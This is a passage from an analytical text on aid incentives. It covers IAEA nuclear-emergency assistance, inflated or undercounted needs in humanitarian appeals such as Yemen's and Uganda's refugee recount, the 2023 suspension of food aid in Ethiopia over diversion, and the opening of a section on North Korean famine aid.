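Japan did not request assistance under the Convention after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and the IAEA did not use RANET. This is weak evidence that the terms deter requests, because Japan could afford the charges, had considerable expertise, and received help directly from other governments, including the United States.

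### Goiânia

Brazil made the first request under the Convention in 1987. A private clinic in Goiânia had moved around the end of 1985 and left behind a machine containing radioactive caesium, without telling the licensing authority. In September 1987 two people looking for scrap metal removed the caesium source and broke it open. Families passed around fragments that glowed blue in the dark. Four people died, and the authorities screened more than 112,000.

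IAEA's *Radiation sources* records that the agency arranged for American medical experts and sent its own specialists. It also arranged monitoring equipment from France, West Germany, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain. Argentina and the Soviet Union sent experts and equipment directly, as did four of the countries already helping through the IAEA. Brazil's request thus drew help from both Cold War blocs. This is only weak evidence against political steering, since instruments and a few experts cost little and Brazil was on reasonable terms with all the helpers.

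Moral hazard is an implausible explanation for this accident, because the clinic abandoned the machine several months before the Chernobyl explosion, and the Convention did not yet exist. Brazil also bore most of the burden of the response. More than 700 workers took part, and they removed about 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) calls the accident the first test of the agency's role under the Convention. The accident hardly tested the rules on payment and liability, because Brazil had signed the Convention but did not ratify it until December 1990. Of the nine states that helped, only Hungary and the Soviet Union had ratified it when the accident happened. The Netherlands was applying it provisionally, but without the claims rules. For the most part, then, governments helped Brazil without the legal protections the Convention's drafters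 had thought they would need.

### Georgia and Ukraine

An accident in Georgia confirms that joining the Convention matters less than its wording might suggest. In December 2001, three men gathering firewood near the village of Lia found two abandoned Soviet-era radiation sources that gave off heat, and used them to keep warm. Georgia asked the IAEA for help, and hospitals in France and Russia treated two of the men. Georgia did not join the Convention until 2018, but it could ask for help because the IAEA also responds to requests from its own member states. As at Goiânia, the danger came from equipment that its owners had abandoned years earlier, and it is hard to see how the prospect of foreign doctors could have encouraged them to abandon it.

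After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine asked for radiation monitors, protective gear and other equipment to keep its nuclear sites safe, and the IAEA arranged deliveries from donor governments. Most of the donors also supported Ukraine in the war. This is consistent with political steering of aid, but Ukraine's need was so plain that impartial donors might have sent the same equipment. The case is also weak evidence about moral hazard, because Russian attacks created the danger.

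Article 3 gives the requesting state the right to direct assistance on its territory, but it does not provide for a state that has lost control of part of that territory. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, and the IAEA experts who arrived that September needed Russia's cooperation to work there. Both countries are parties to the Convention, yet Ukraine cannot exercise its legal right to direct assistance at the plant.

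### Prevention in a separate treaty

A state's duty to run its reactors safely comes from the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, not the Assistance Convention. The preamble to the 1994 convention, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. Parties to that convention report on their safety measures and review one another's reports, but face no penalty for poor performance.

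The preamble mentions the Assistance Convention, but neither treaty makes help depend on a state's safety record. A government that neglects its reactors can ask for help on the same terms as a careful one. Such a condition would give governments another reason to invest in safety, though probably a weak one, because the help covers so little of the loss. It would also deny help to people exposed to radiation because their government had failed an inspection.

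The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land, while the Assistance Convention covers any radiological emergency. An accident with an abandoned hospital machine, like the one in Goiânia, therefore falls under the treaty on assistance but not the one on prevention. The IAEA's code of conduct for radioactive sources is not legally binding.

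## Inflated needs and beneficiary counts in humanitarian appeals

When a war or a drought affects 20 million people, the UN and its partners have to estimate what is needed, often from a few surveys. No small team can find this out by visiting, as an IAEA team can before other governments send help after a nuclear accident. Many of the organisations that produce the estimates will also spend the money the appeal raises.

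### How an appeal gets its figures

UN agencies and charities that deal with the same kind of need, such as food or health, plan together in groups called clusters. Their surveys feed into a Humanitarian Needs Overview, which estimates how many people in the country need help. In a Humanitarian Response Plan, the organisations then state how many of these people they aim to help and how much money they want from donors. Later they report how many people they reached.

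| Figure | Who supplies it | Who gains if it is high |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | Clusters, from surveys that local authorities may control | The authorities, whose area attracts more aid, and every organisation in the appeal |
| People targeted | Agencies and charities, through their clusters | The same organisations, which can justify more staff |
| Cost | The same organisations | Their country offices and headquarters |
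| People reached | Agencies and the local partners that deliver the aid | Both, because past money looks well spent |

Vuylsteke (2021), in *When Aid Goes Awry, Part 2*, a report on Yemen for the Sana'a Center think tank, draws on interviews and her own work there to describe several of these incentives. UN agencies pay for part of their head offices out of country budgets, so a large operation supports staff in New York, Geneva and Rome. When a cluster coordinator asked charities in 2020 to work in fewer places and improve their work there, one decided not to because wide coverage looked better to its donors. But organisations also have a reason not to set their targets too high, because they will have to report at the end of the year that they missed them.

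A figure can be high for honest or dishonest reasons. Suppose a camp's register lists 10,000 refugees. If an official has added 1,000 invented names and sells their rations, that is fraud. If 1,000 people appear twice, that is double counting, which may be a family's deliberate act or a clerk's mistake. If an agency also counts 4,000 nearby villagers who have lost a week's wages, it is using a wide definition of need. If fighting has kept staff out of the camp for a year, the agency is honestly uncertain, and its figure may be too high or too low.

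### Why exaggeration spreads

Suppose two crises each need $100 million, but donors have only $100 million for both and divide it in proportion to what each appeal requests.

| | A requests | B requests | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| A doubles its request | 200 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Both double their requests | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose relief teams in A and B each need 100 units of aid, and donors divide 100 units in proportion to the teams' requests. If only A doubles its request, it gains about 17 units and people in B lose the same amount. If both double their requests, neither gains, but donors appear to have met only 25% of the need instead of 50%. A's staff may know this and still double their request because they expect B's staff to do the same. If both teams could rely on donors to meet honest requests in full, neither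 would need to exaggerate to help everyone.

Donors who suspect exaggeration will discount the requests they receive. For example, two teams might each request $120 million when one needs the full amount and the other needs $60 million. Donors cannot tell which request is inflated, but they know from experience that real needs average 75% of requests, so they give each team $90 million. The total is right, but the honest team is $30 million short and the other gets $30 million more than it needs. If donors apply the same discount next year, the honest team will have to request $160 million to receive the $120 million it needs.

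Hope Michelson and her co-authors interviewed more than 20 humanitarian decision-makers and analysts for *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025). A common concern was that official hunger figures were regularly and substantially inflated.

### Uganda's recount of refugees

Uganda is a rare case in which beneficiaries were recounted. At the start of 2018, the government's register listed about 1.4 million refugees, the most in Africa. After allegations that officials had inflated the numbers, the government suspended several officials, including its commissioner for refugees. From March to October, the government and the UN refugee agency checked refugees in person, using fingerprints and iris scans, and found about 1.1 million.

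The register had overstated the total by more than a quarter. At a hypothetical $10 worth of food per name each month, the 300,000 surplus names would have cost $36 million a year.

Fraud, double counting and an out-of-date list can all produce a gap like the one the recount found, so the recount does not show that officials had invented 300,000 people. Refugees from South Sudan sometimes go home or move to towns without telling anyone, some people had probably registered more than once, and refugees who missed the check also dropped out of the total. Uganda still had more than a million refugees to support, so a donor that halved its aid in response to the scandal would have overcorrected.

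### Yemen's changing totals

Aid organisations raised more than $17 billion for Yemen between 2015 and 2020. In December 2020 the UN estimated that 24.3 million of the country's 29.8 million people needed help. In March 2021 it lowered that estimate to 20.7 million and the number of people it aimed to help from 19 million to 16 million, although it described the crisis as worsening both times.

Vuylsteke thinks such figures can appear arbitrary, but she also offers a more innocent explanation. The December estimate was largely carried over from the previous plan, which relied mostly on data from 2016 to 2018, while the March estimate, which was 15% lower, could draw on new surveys. Planners had also cut the 2016 estimate of 21.2 million, which was based on a phone survey, by 11% to 18.8 million the next year, when they considered their data more accurate. Two revisions are not many, but they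 suggest that planners overestimated the total when they lacked data.

The 2021 revision also affected Yemen's reputation as the world's worst crisis. According to the Sana'a Center's *Challenging the Narratives*, 77% of Syrians and 74% of South Sudanese needed help at the end of 2020. Yemen ranked above both countries under the first estimate of 82% of its population, but below them under the revised estimate of 69%.

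Broad definitions probably inflated the counts more than fabrication did. Vuylsteke found that planners used the highest estimates available, that each cluster calculated need differently, and that the plans counted anyone who required "some form" of assistance. Under that definition, a family that needs a water filter can count the same as one that is starving. Even a single agency may use more than one measure. In *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*, Rose and Collins (2025) compared two tools that the World Food Programme (WFP) uses to assess acute hunger.

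Everyone Vuylsteke interviewed thought the real need was lower than the official figures suggested. However, she chose whom to interview and was already critical of the operation. Interviewees in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The challenges of humanitarian information and analysis* were more divided. Some thought organisations inflated Yemen's numbers to attract money, while others thought organisations understated them to avoid annoying one side in the war.

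The count of people reached has different problems. Aid organisations reported helping 13.7 million Yemenis in 2019. Some of Vuylsteke's informants said this figure came from the month when the most people received food, but WFP's records show 12.73 million people in that month. Using the peak month avoids counting the same person 12 times, and it may miss people who received help only in other months. But it counts someone who received one ration the same as someone who received food all year. It also measures food sent out rather than food that arrived, and diversion in Yemen is well documented. Researchers from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières wrote in MSF-CRASH's *Yemen, Hodeidah, 1 May 2019* that they did not know how the UN had produced its national totals.

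Yemen's cholera figures show how pay can distort a count without anyone at the top planning it. Health workers had not received their government salaries since 2016, so two UN agencies paid those who staffed cholera treatment centres. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University, whose review Vuylsteke cites, thought this gave staff a reason to make the centres look busy. They found that suspected cases included people with ordinary diarrhoea and often patients who had come about something else. In 2019 the centres reported 825,000 suspected cases. Laboratories tested about 1% of them and confirmed cholera in 55% of those tested. The share of true cases among the rest is unknown, so aid workers could not tell where the disease was worst.

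### Warnings of famine

Governments, UN agencies and charities jointly assess hunger in more than 30 countries through the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Of its five phases, phase 3 is crisis, phase 4 is emergency and phase 5 is catastrophe or famine. An area is in famine only if at least 20% of households face extreme food shortages, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 die each day.

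*When Aid Goes Awry, Part 2.1*, a companion report by Vuylsteke, compares these tests with what UN leaders told donors about Yemen. In February 2019 António Guterres, the secretary-general, said almost 10 million Yemenis were "just one step away from famine", and donors pledged $2.6 billion within hours. The latest IPC analysis had put about 5 million people in phase 4, though that count reflected the food aid already arriving. The number in phase 4 fell from 6.8 million in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2020, and no IPC analysis during the war had found a famine, but in November 2020 Guterres warned of the worst famine in decades.

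That record does not prove the warnings false, because a warning that brings in enough food to prevent a famine will look exaggerated afterwards. WFP was feeding 1.8 million Yemenis a month at the end of 2015 and reported feeding more than 12 million by early 2020. Warnings should be judged by whether the evidence supported them when they were given. Guterres's 2020 statement was poorly supported by that standard, because the IPC considered famine unlikely in an analysis published less than two weeks later.

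### Whether hunger figures are too high or too low

Michelson and her colleagues tested the suspicion that needs are inflated. The IPC had asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara, where one of the researchers works. They examined nearly 10,000 local assessments made in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people.

Working groups of analysts make these assessments in private. If they judge that at least 20% of an area's people are in phase 3 or worse, the whole area is classified as in crisis and in urgent need of help. This threshold creates an incentive to exaggerate, as FEMA's damage indicator does for American states. If analysts exaggerated to attract money, an unusually large number of areas should be rated at 20% or just above.

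Michelson and colleagues grouped the assessments into five-percentage-point intervals and fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many would fall in each interval if there were no threshold.

| Share of people in phase 3 or worse | Assessments compared with the smooth curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (within the margin of error) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

An unusually large number of areas fall just below the crisis threshold, not just above it as the donors suspected. When analysts are unsure, they seem to keep an area out of the crisis category.

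For 1,849 assessments, the researchers also had the household survey results that the analysts had used, such as how varied people's diets were and whether they had skipped meals. Each indicator gives its own estimate of the number of hungry people. The analysts counted 226.9 million people in phase 3 or worse, while a simple average of the indicators gave 293.1 million. By that comparison, the IPC missed more than one in five hungry people. Using only the worst indicator in each area would give 488.2 million.

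The evidence of undercounting at the threshold is stronger than the estimate of the total undercount. There is no reason for actual hunger rates to cluster just below 20%, so the analysts' caution is the most likely explanation. But the threshold accounts for only about 6.5% of the estimated undercount. The rest of the estimate assumes that the average of the indicators is correct. Michelson and colleagues found that leaving out any one indicator did not change their conclusion, but this test would not reveal whether all the indicators were too high. Households that hope for food aid may tell interviewers that they eat less than they do, and an experienced analyst would be right to discount such answers. In Afghanistan, the only country with enough data to check, the researchers also could not rule out that analysts had lowered their counts because food aid was on its way.

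The gap was largest where the indicators disagreed most, and it disappeared for phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer. Michelson and colleagues suggest that analysts may undercount because they know donors suspect them of overcounting. If so, donors who discount the figures are lowering counts that analysts have already lowered.

These results do not rule out inflated totals in Yemen's appeals. An appeal's total covers every kind of need, from food to schooling, and planners can define need much more loosely than the IPC defines hunger. The overall totals may therefore be too high even if the hunger figures they are partly based on are too low.

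### Governments that hide a disaster

Authorities do not always seek as much aid as possible, and some have suppressed evidence of need. The Houthi authorities, who control most of Yemen's population, blocked three national surveys in 2019 and withheld the results of a malnutrition survey they had approved in 2020. In December 2024, Sudan's military-led government suspended its participation in the IPC just before the IPC reported famine in five areas. In 1985, Sudan's government presented conditions as normal during a famine comparable to Ethiopia's because it feared exposing the failure of its farm policies.

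In the working paper *No relief*, Grossman (2024) retells the 1985 episode and argues that such silence follows a pattern. Donors regard a flood as bad luck, so a government that asks for help looks responsible. A drought develops over months, so asking for help suggests that the government failed to act in time. Leaders who want long-term development aid, which gives them more control over the money, therefore have a reason to present a drought as an ordinary hardship.

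Grossman collected data on 546 floods and droughts in poorer countries from 1989 to 2019, each affecting at least 1% of the population. Governments asked for foreign aid after only 27% of these disasters. Governments were 15 percentage points more likely to ask for aid after a flood than after a drought, and 14 points more likely to declare an emergency. Interviews and a survey of 400 officials in Niger suggested that officials preferred development aid and cared how donors saw them.

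The gap between floods and droughts has other possible causes. There is no obvious day to declare a drought emergency, and droughts often strike countries that already have a yearly UN appeal, so the government may see no need for a separate request. Grossman also finds that foreign ratings of a country's political and economic risk worsened after its government asked for help with a drought, but not after a request for help with a flood. This supports her account, though a drought bad enough to prompt a request may itself damage the economy and therefore the ratings.

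If Grossman is right, governments' fear for their reputation partly offsets charity hazard. A government that expects to look incompetent when it asks for drought relief has a reason to store grain and dig wells before a drought. But it can also avoid embarrassment by hiding the hunger, which costs less than preparing for it.

### Remedies

In 2016 the main donors and agencies agreed that assessments of need should be joint, impartial and open. A joint survey stops each agency from choosing the figures that suit it, but it means that one bad source can mislead everyone. Yemen's 2018 joint survey was supposed to interview households, but the Houthi authorities blocked this, so the teams questioned selected local informants, whose answers could not show what share of families needed help. Vuylsteke also cites *Constraints and Complexities of Information and Analysis in Humanitarian Emergencies*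 (Maxwell, Hailey and colleagues, 2019), which found that authorities on both sides collected most of Yemen's data or helped collect it. Donors complained that they had to allocate money without seeing the data they needed.

Independent review has a better record. In 2018 food experts wanted to classify parts of Yemen as being in famine, but nutrition experts saw no evidence for it. A committee of outside specialists reviewed the case, and the final analysis found no famine. The review could not control what UN leaders later told donors, and reviewers depend on the data they can see. In 2020 outside experts had only summary tables because the Houthis banned taking raw data out of the country. Reviewers could do more if they also compared old appeals with later counts and published the results. In the invented example, a team whose past requests had proved accurate could then ask for 120 and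 receive it.

Biometric registration, as in Uganda, removes duplicate and invented names from a list. It doesn't measure whether the real people on the list are hungry, so it doesn't correct wide definitions or poor estimates of need. It also puts the people it registers at risk. BIC-RHR, in a policy brief on Yemen, warns of the dangers of collecting large amounts of personal data in exchange for aid. In 2021 it emerged that Bangladesh had shared personal data on Rohingya refugees, collected jointly with the UN refugee agency, with Myanmar, whose army had driven them out. Agencies have to weigh such dangers against the savings, which are large only if the existing list is as inaccurate as Uganda's was.

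Since 2025 the UN has narrowed its appeals and also ranked the people they cover by urgency. For 2026 it gave first priority to 87 million of the 135 million people it planned to reach, at a cost of $23 billion. This ranking addresses the complaint that appeals lump together the starving and the merely poor. But if donors fund only the first group, every organisation has a reason to describe its own area as severe, because an honest assessment of moderate need will bring in no money.

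Ranking also requires better data than a simple total, and the data have worsened. The American-funded famine warning network FEWS NET went offline from January to June 2025 when the United States paused foreign aid, and the World Bank notes that only one of that year's three regular assessments could inform the Bank's preliminary estimate. According to Down To Earth's *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver*, the main international report on food crises counted more than 266 million people facing acute hunger in 47 countries in 2025, but warned that gaps in the data hid the true scale. A country without a recent survey may now rank lower because nobody has measured its hunger, whether or not its government wanted to hide it.

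## The diversion of food aid in Ethiopia

Food aid is diverted when officials, soldiers or traders take it, before or after it reaches the people it is meant for. A hungry family that sells part of its own ration is not diverting aid, although the sacks look the same in a market. Adding invented names to a list of recipients raises an appeal's total and leaves surplus food with whoever runs the distribution. In 2023, American officials found donated grain in mills and markets across Ethiopia. The United States and the World Food Programme (WFP) then stopped most food aid to the country for about five months.

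### Discovery and suspension

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's government fought forces from the northern region of Tigray, and foreign aid staff could seldom visit the region. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) resumed regular trips there in February 2023. A month later, one of its workers in the town of Sheraro saw a truck full of USAID grain heading away from the camp that was supposed to receive it, and followed it with several colleagues, according to Paravicini and Stecklow's Reuters investigation, *UN food agency failed to act as U.S. aid was looted* (October 2024). Africanews' *Hunger kills hundreds after US and UN pause food aid* (2023) reported that American officials found enough food for 134,000 people on sale in one market in the town of Shire.

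USAID and WFP suspended food aid to Tigray in early May. By then USAID staff were also visiting mills and markets elsewhere, and they found diversion in most of the regions they checked. USAID stopped food aid to the whole country on 7 June and WFP followed on 9 June. According to DW's *WFP temporarily halts food aid to Ethiopia* (2023), WFP continued its school meals and its nutrition programmes for young children and mothers.

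Aid returned in stages. WFP (2025) records that it restarted some distributions in Tigray during the summer, using an interim registration system. Igoe (2023) reported that USAID resumed food aid to refugees in October, after shifting some duties away from the government. On 14 November, USAID announced that it was resuming aid to the rest of the country for a one-year trial.

### How food could disappear unseen

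Ethiopian authorities controlled nearly every step between WFP's warehouses and the recipients. According to an internal audit covering June 2021 to August 2022 (WFP, 2023), the federal government estimated how many people in each area needed food. Regional governments chose the households, kept the lists on paper, set the date of each distribution and told WFP how much to bring. WFP then delivered the food to local partners, who stored it and handed it out. Outside Tigray, which the auditors could not visit, 30 of WFP's 45 partners were government bodies.

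Suppose a village has 800 hungry people and an official reports 1,000. WFP delivers 15 tonnes, or 15 kilograms for each person reported. The official hands out 12 tonnes, sells three and reports feeding 1,000 people. The request, the delivery and the report all match. WFP received only totals, so it could not detect the theft from its paperwork. Someone would have had to check the names or count the people in the queue.

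Some evidence suggests that officials padded the lists. One aid worker told Reuters that typists who copied out lists of about 100,000 names found thousands of duplicates. WFP's country director at the time told its investigators that the whole problem of diversion was "linked to inflated numbers". Ethiopia's relief agency denied any systematic intent to inflate the numbers.

Monitors covered only 34% of WFP's active sites outside Tigray in 2022, and two districts in the Afar region had gone more than a year without a visit. The exception was the Somali region, where outside monitors covered 86% of relief and nutrition activities. From January to April 2022, monitors there reported 88 cases of misused food, involving 261 tonnes. These reports probably reflect closer monitoring rather than more theft than elsewhere. WFP recorded losses of only about 1% of its food nationwide, but it did not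 systematically check what its partners reported.

Oversight was no better at USAID, the largest donor. In 2021, with famine threatening, its humanitarian bureau adopted a "no regrets" approach, expanding aid despite knowing that it could not monitor the aid adequately. American humanitarian funding for Ethiopia rose from $522 million in the 2020 fiscal year to more than $1.5 billion in 2022. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) found that three officials oversaw $1.4 billion in emergency food awards, and that one of them handled ten of these awards and 30 others. The officials relied mainly on fortnightly video calls with WFP and with Catholic Relief Services, an American charity that led the other main food operation.

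Both organisations had to report theft promptly. Between October 2021 and April 2023, Catholic Relief Services reported 23 incidents and WFP reported three. After USAID reminded WFP of this requirement, WFP sent 15 reports in about two months, some of them about incidents almost a year old.

### Who took the food

In June 2023, Addis Standard's *Donor-funded food diversion in Ethiopia 'coordinated, criminal scheme'* quoted a leaked memo in which a group of foreign donors made the gravest accusation. Other investigators reached different conclusions.

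| Account | Where investigators looked | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' memo, June 2023 | 63 flour mills in seven regions | Federal and regional government bodies appeared to orchestrate the scheme, and military units benefited |
| WFP's investigators, 2024–25 | Tigray, Gambella and Somali regions | No evidence of a large-scale scheme before distribution involving WFP's staff or partners |
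| Tigray's regional authorities, 2023 | Tigray | Thieves took over 7,000 tonnes of wheat, and those involved included soldiers, businessmen, city leaders and leaders of the prime minister's party |
| Ethiopia's relief agency | The government's own inquiry | Neither the army nor the federal government diverted large quantities |

The memo passed on what USAID staff had seen, so it does not independently confirm USAID's findings. In an internal USAID presentation that Reuters saw, one mill manager said he processed enough donated wheat for the national army to feed 20,000 soldiers a month. A photograph of shipping records in the presentation showed that the Tigrayan army had sent another mill about 3,000 tonnes in USAID sacks. If this evidence is genuine, soldiers on both sides received the food, but it does not show who organised the supply or how high up the orders came from. By October 2024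 USAID had neither published its findings nor named a suspect.

The relief agency called the findings an attempt "to smear the Ethiopian army". Tigray's government also denied that its forces had used diverted aid, but said recipients often "contributed" to what it called its citizen army. Its own inquiry did find large-scale theft. By September 2023 the region's leader had announced the arrest of 480 officials, according to Associated Press' *Researchers have verified 1,329 hunger deaths in Ethiopia's Tigray region* (2023). However, Tigray's leaders had just fought a war against the federal government, so they had an obvious motive to blame the prime minister's party.

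WFP's finding rests on investigations in only three regions, whereas USAID had found diversion in six regions and one self-governing city. WFP's investigators found no sign that its employees had taken part in theft. In Tigray, according to Paravicini and Stecklow, they concluded that Ethiopian and Tigrayan officials had inflated the lists, but found too little evidence that the officials had done so deliberately to divert aid. This largely absolves the government but does not rule out its involvement. WFP also notes that incidents for which local authorities appear responsible fall outside these investigators' mandate. Where nobody had recorded who received the food, investigators would have struggled to find evidence of theft even if it was common.

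In Tigray, the investigators mainly blamed recipients, who they said had resold rations or registered more than once. Some certainly did resell food. A single mother in a camp in Shire told Reuters that she sold food to buy medicine, and traders who buy from thousands of such families could supply a market. But resale is a much weaker explanation for the 3,000 tonnes, or nearly 200,000 monthly rations, that an army sent to one mill.

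Reuters separately alleged that WFP had known of thefts for years and failed to act. Four UN workers and diplomats said that WFP's own staff and other organisations had warned it as early as 2021, but that it feared the government would retaliate by letting fewer trucks into Tigray. WFP said it lacked enough detail to comment, and the relief agency denied that the government would have restricted the trucks. Most of the allegation is compatible with WFP's finding, since an agency can ignore theft without taking part in it. USAID also stayed silent, although two witnesses who described grain leaving in vehicles with Eritrean number plates in 2021 said they had told USAID as well.

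Relief to Tigray had been disputed before. During the famine of 1984 and 1985, foreign charities sent money and food into areas held by the Tigray People's Liberation Front, then a rebel movement. In 2010 the BBC broadcast claims by former rebels that the movement had spent most of the relief money on weapons and politics. One said he had posed as a grain merchant to take a charity's cash. Others involved in the relief effort denied the claims, and the BBC later apologised for implying, without evidence, that money from the Band Aid and Live Aid appeals had bought arms. In a 1985 assessment, the CIA had judged it almost certain that insurgents were diverting some relief money to military use, but nobody has established how much.

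### The cost of stopping

Twenty million people needed food aid, and press reports often gave that figure as the number affected by the suspension, although it included people who had not been receiving aid from USAID or WFP. WFP gave relief food to 6.4 million Ethiopians and 760,000 refugees in 2022, and Catholic Relief Services and its partners fed others. These totals are uncertain because WFP took most of them from the lists that officials may have padded.

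In Tigray, about 5.4 million of the region's 6 million people relied on aid. A survey of roughly 5,100 households there found that the share facing severe hunger rose from 5% in February 2023 to 11% in August. The humanitarian network that ran the survey attributed the increase partly to the suspension.

The best-known death toll, 1,329 hunger deaths, comes from a household census that local health authorities and Mekelle University conducted in August 2023. It covered nine of Tigray's 88 subdistricts and 53 of its 643 camps for displaced people. The count began at the ceasefire in November 2022, about six months before aid was suspended, so some of these people died while aid was still officially being delivered. A later DW report nevertheless attributed all the deaths to the aid cuts.

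Monthly deaths are a better guide. In the areas studied, deaths from all causes rose from 159 in March to 305 in July. The suspension probably contributed to that increase, although food is usually scarcest before the autumn harvest and families may have remembered recent deaths more reliably. Even before the suspension, according to the medical charity MSF, its teams were seeing acute malnutrition well above the World Health Organization's emergency threshold of 15%. The suspension very likely caused deaths, probably hundreds or more given how little of Tigray the census covered, but no study has separated its effect from those of war, drought and stolen food.

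Donors faced the commitment problem in Ethiopia, where they had rules against diversion but did not enforce them while famine threatened. USAID officials told the inspector general that WFP was "untouchable" and that stricter terms were pointless because WFP would not follow them. Hiring outside monitors could have taken more than two years under USAID's procedures, and officials cared more about delivering food. Anyone stealing food therefore had good reason to expect that deliveries would continue.

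When the donors stopped food aid, they came close to what Buchanan called strategic courage. The US government and the UN wanted Ethiopia's government to give up control of food deliveries, and it accepted changes before USAID resumed aid. Displaced families bore the harm of reforming a system that officials had run. Inkstick's *Stopping Food Aid Is Punishing Ethiopia's Most Vulnerable People* called the strategy unnecessarily extreme and cruel, while USAID described it as a last resort.

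WFP distributed about 6,200 tonnes of food a month in Tigray between June 2021 and August 2022. At that rate, a five-month halt would have withheld roughly 31,000 tonnes, more than four times the 7,000 tonnes that Tigray's authorities said thieves had taken. Donors could distribute the withheld food later, and thieves would have taken some of it had deliveries continued. But starving people cannot wait five months, so the halt is hard to justify unless theft was far larger than reported or no quicker reform was possible.

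### New controls and what auditors found

WFP took over several of the tasks that officials had performed in general food distributions.

| Task | Before the suspension | By 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating need | Mainly government | Mainly government, with WFP's surveys as a supplement |
| Choosing households | Regional governments | WFP and charities, with local communities |
| Keeping the list | Regional governments, on paper | WFP, in a digital registry |
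| Handing out food | Regional governments and charities | Charities |

Staff now go door to door to check the lists and repeat the selection if more than 15% of households are wrongly included or left out. WFP also fitted its trucks with GPS and increased monitoring. In the village example, an official who invented 200 people would now have to get them past both the charity that registers households and the one that hands out the food.

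The later audit raised WFP's rating in Ethiopia from "major improvement needed" to "some improvement needed". By May 2025 WFP was processing 70% of its food distributions through its new registry. The auditors found only 508 possible cases of someone collecting food twice, or 0.03% of transactions, although WFP did not yet check fingerprints or other biometric data at collection. Neither audit team reached Tigray, where the scandal began. Travel restrictions forced the second team to cancel its visit.

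WFP gave relief to 4.1 million people in 2024, excluding refugees, compared with 6.4 million in 2022. WFP had less money and had narrowed its help to the hungriest areas, so the fall is not clear evidence that the new registry had removed invented names. The government remains the main source of figures on need, and the UN left Ethiopia out of its 2025 global count because the parties could not agree on a number.

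Recipients still sell food, mostly to pay for things such as soap, clean water and the milling of their grain. Better registration cannot prevent this. Giving cash instead would reduce it, but the auditors found that donors had little interest in funding cash aid. They also found that WFP had never clearly defined diversion, which leaves the agency open to accusations of theft whenever a sack of donated food appears in a market.

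The largest remaining gap is in nutrition programmes and school meals, which served about 40% of recipients in 2024. WFP's reforms did not fully cover these programmes, and regional governments still help to run them. In January 2025 American investigators learned that sellers were offering USAID-branded food for malnourished children on an Ethiopian website. According to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *U.S.-Funded Food Commodities Diverted to Online Marketplace in Ethiopia*, investigators counted 25 listings but could not verify the quantity or whether the products were genuine.

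Closer control is also expensive. WFP estimated in June 2024 that the reforms and the pause had added $88.9 million to its costs. That is about a fifth of its direct spending in Ethiopia in 2024. The recurring expense of working through charities instead of regional governments made up 71% of the estimate. By August 2025 the operation was $187 million short for the next six months, and WFP expected to cut at least 37% of its posts in the country.

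## Food aid to North Korea

By stopping aid for five months, donors changed how Ethiopia distributed food. Threats to stop aid achieved less in North Korea, whose government tolerated extreme hunger and could often turn to another donor.

### The famine and the appeal of 1995

Before the famine, the North Korean state banned private trade in grain and fed 60–70% of the population through rations. Its farms needed large amounts of fertiliser, which depended on imported oil. The Soviet Union had long supplied fuel at subsidised prices, but in 1990 it demanded world prices in foreign currency. By 1993 imports from Russia were a tenth of their 1987–90 average. China became the main supplier of oil and food, but in 1993 it too began to demand cash. The next year it sent less than half as much grain.

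In *Famine in North Korea*, Haggard and Noland (2007) estimate that the famine killed between 600,000 and 1 million people, or 3–5% of the population, before it ended in 1998. Other estimates range from 225,000, the government's figure, to 3.5 million.

In the summer of 1995, severe floods gave the North Korean government an opportunity to ask for international aid. It said the floods had destroyed nearly 2 million tonnes of grain, and it renamed the office that sought aid the Flood Damage Rehabilitation Committee. Haggard and Noland argue that the floods worsened a crisis already years old. By US Department of Agriculture estimates, the grain harvest had fallen by a third between 1990 and 1994, from 5.1 million tonnes to 3.4 million. The government evidently knew food was short, because it launched a "let's eat two meals a day" campaign in 1991.

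North Korea officially reported harvests of about 9 million tonnes a year until 1993 and only 2.5 million in 1996. Haggard and Noland suspect that the government first overstated its harvests to avoid looking weak during a nuclear dispute with the United States, and then had reason to exaggerate the collapse once it wanted aid. Part of the drop may reflect a switch from weighing grain with husks to weighing it without them. But Noland (2022) also says in *North Korean Food Insecurity* that the country has tended to understate its supplies in bad times to attract more help.

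Whether the government acted too late is disputed. Feffer (2006), in *North Korea and the International Politics of Famine*, rejects the charge of "culpable slowness". He points out that North Korea increased its food imports between 1986 and 1993, sought international help in the early 1990s, and later approached its traditional enemies, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Donors then took two years to respond on a large scale. However, when WFP sent a team in 1991, its hosts showed it no evidence of special need. Local officials also hid poor harvests from their superiors. In a 1996 speech smuggled out of the country, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, apparently said that the United States would invade if it knew the army lacked rice.

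This secrecy fits poorly with the idea that expected relief caused the famine. A government that had neglected its farms because it counted on foreign donors would have had good reason to publicize the shortage early. Fear of looking weak better explains the delay. Blaming the floods also fits Grossman's argument that governments find it easier to ask for help after a flood than after a slow failure.

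### Aid in place of imports

The clearest sign of moral hazard came after aid arrived. The table shows North Korea's total grain imports, including purchases and aid, in thousands of tonnes.

| | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From China | 300 | 620 | 740 | 305 | 153 | 547 | 867 |
| From elsewhere | 990 | 210 | 353 | 185 | 809 | 503 | 763 |
| Total | 1,290 | 830 | 1,093 | 490 | 962 | 1,050 | 1,630 |

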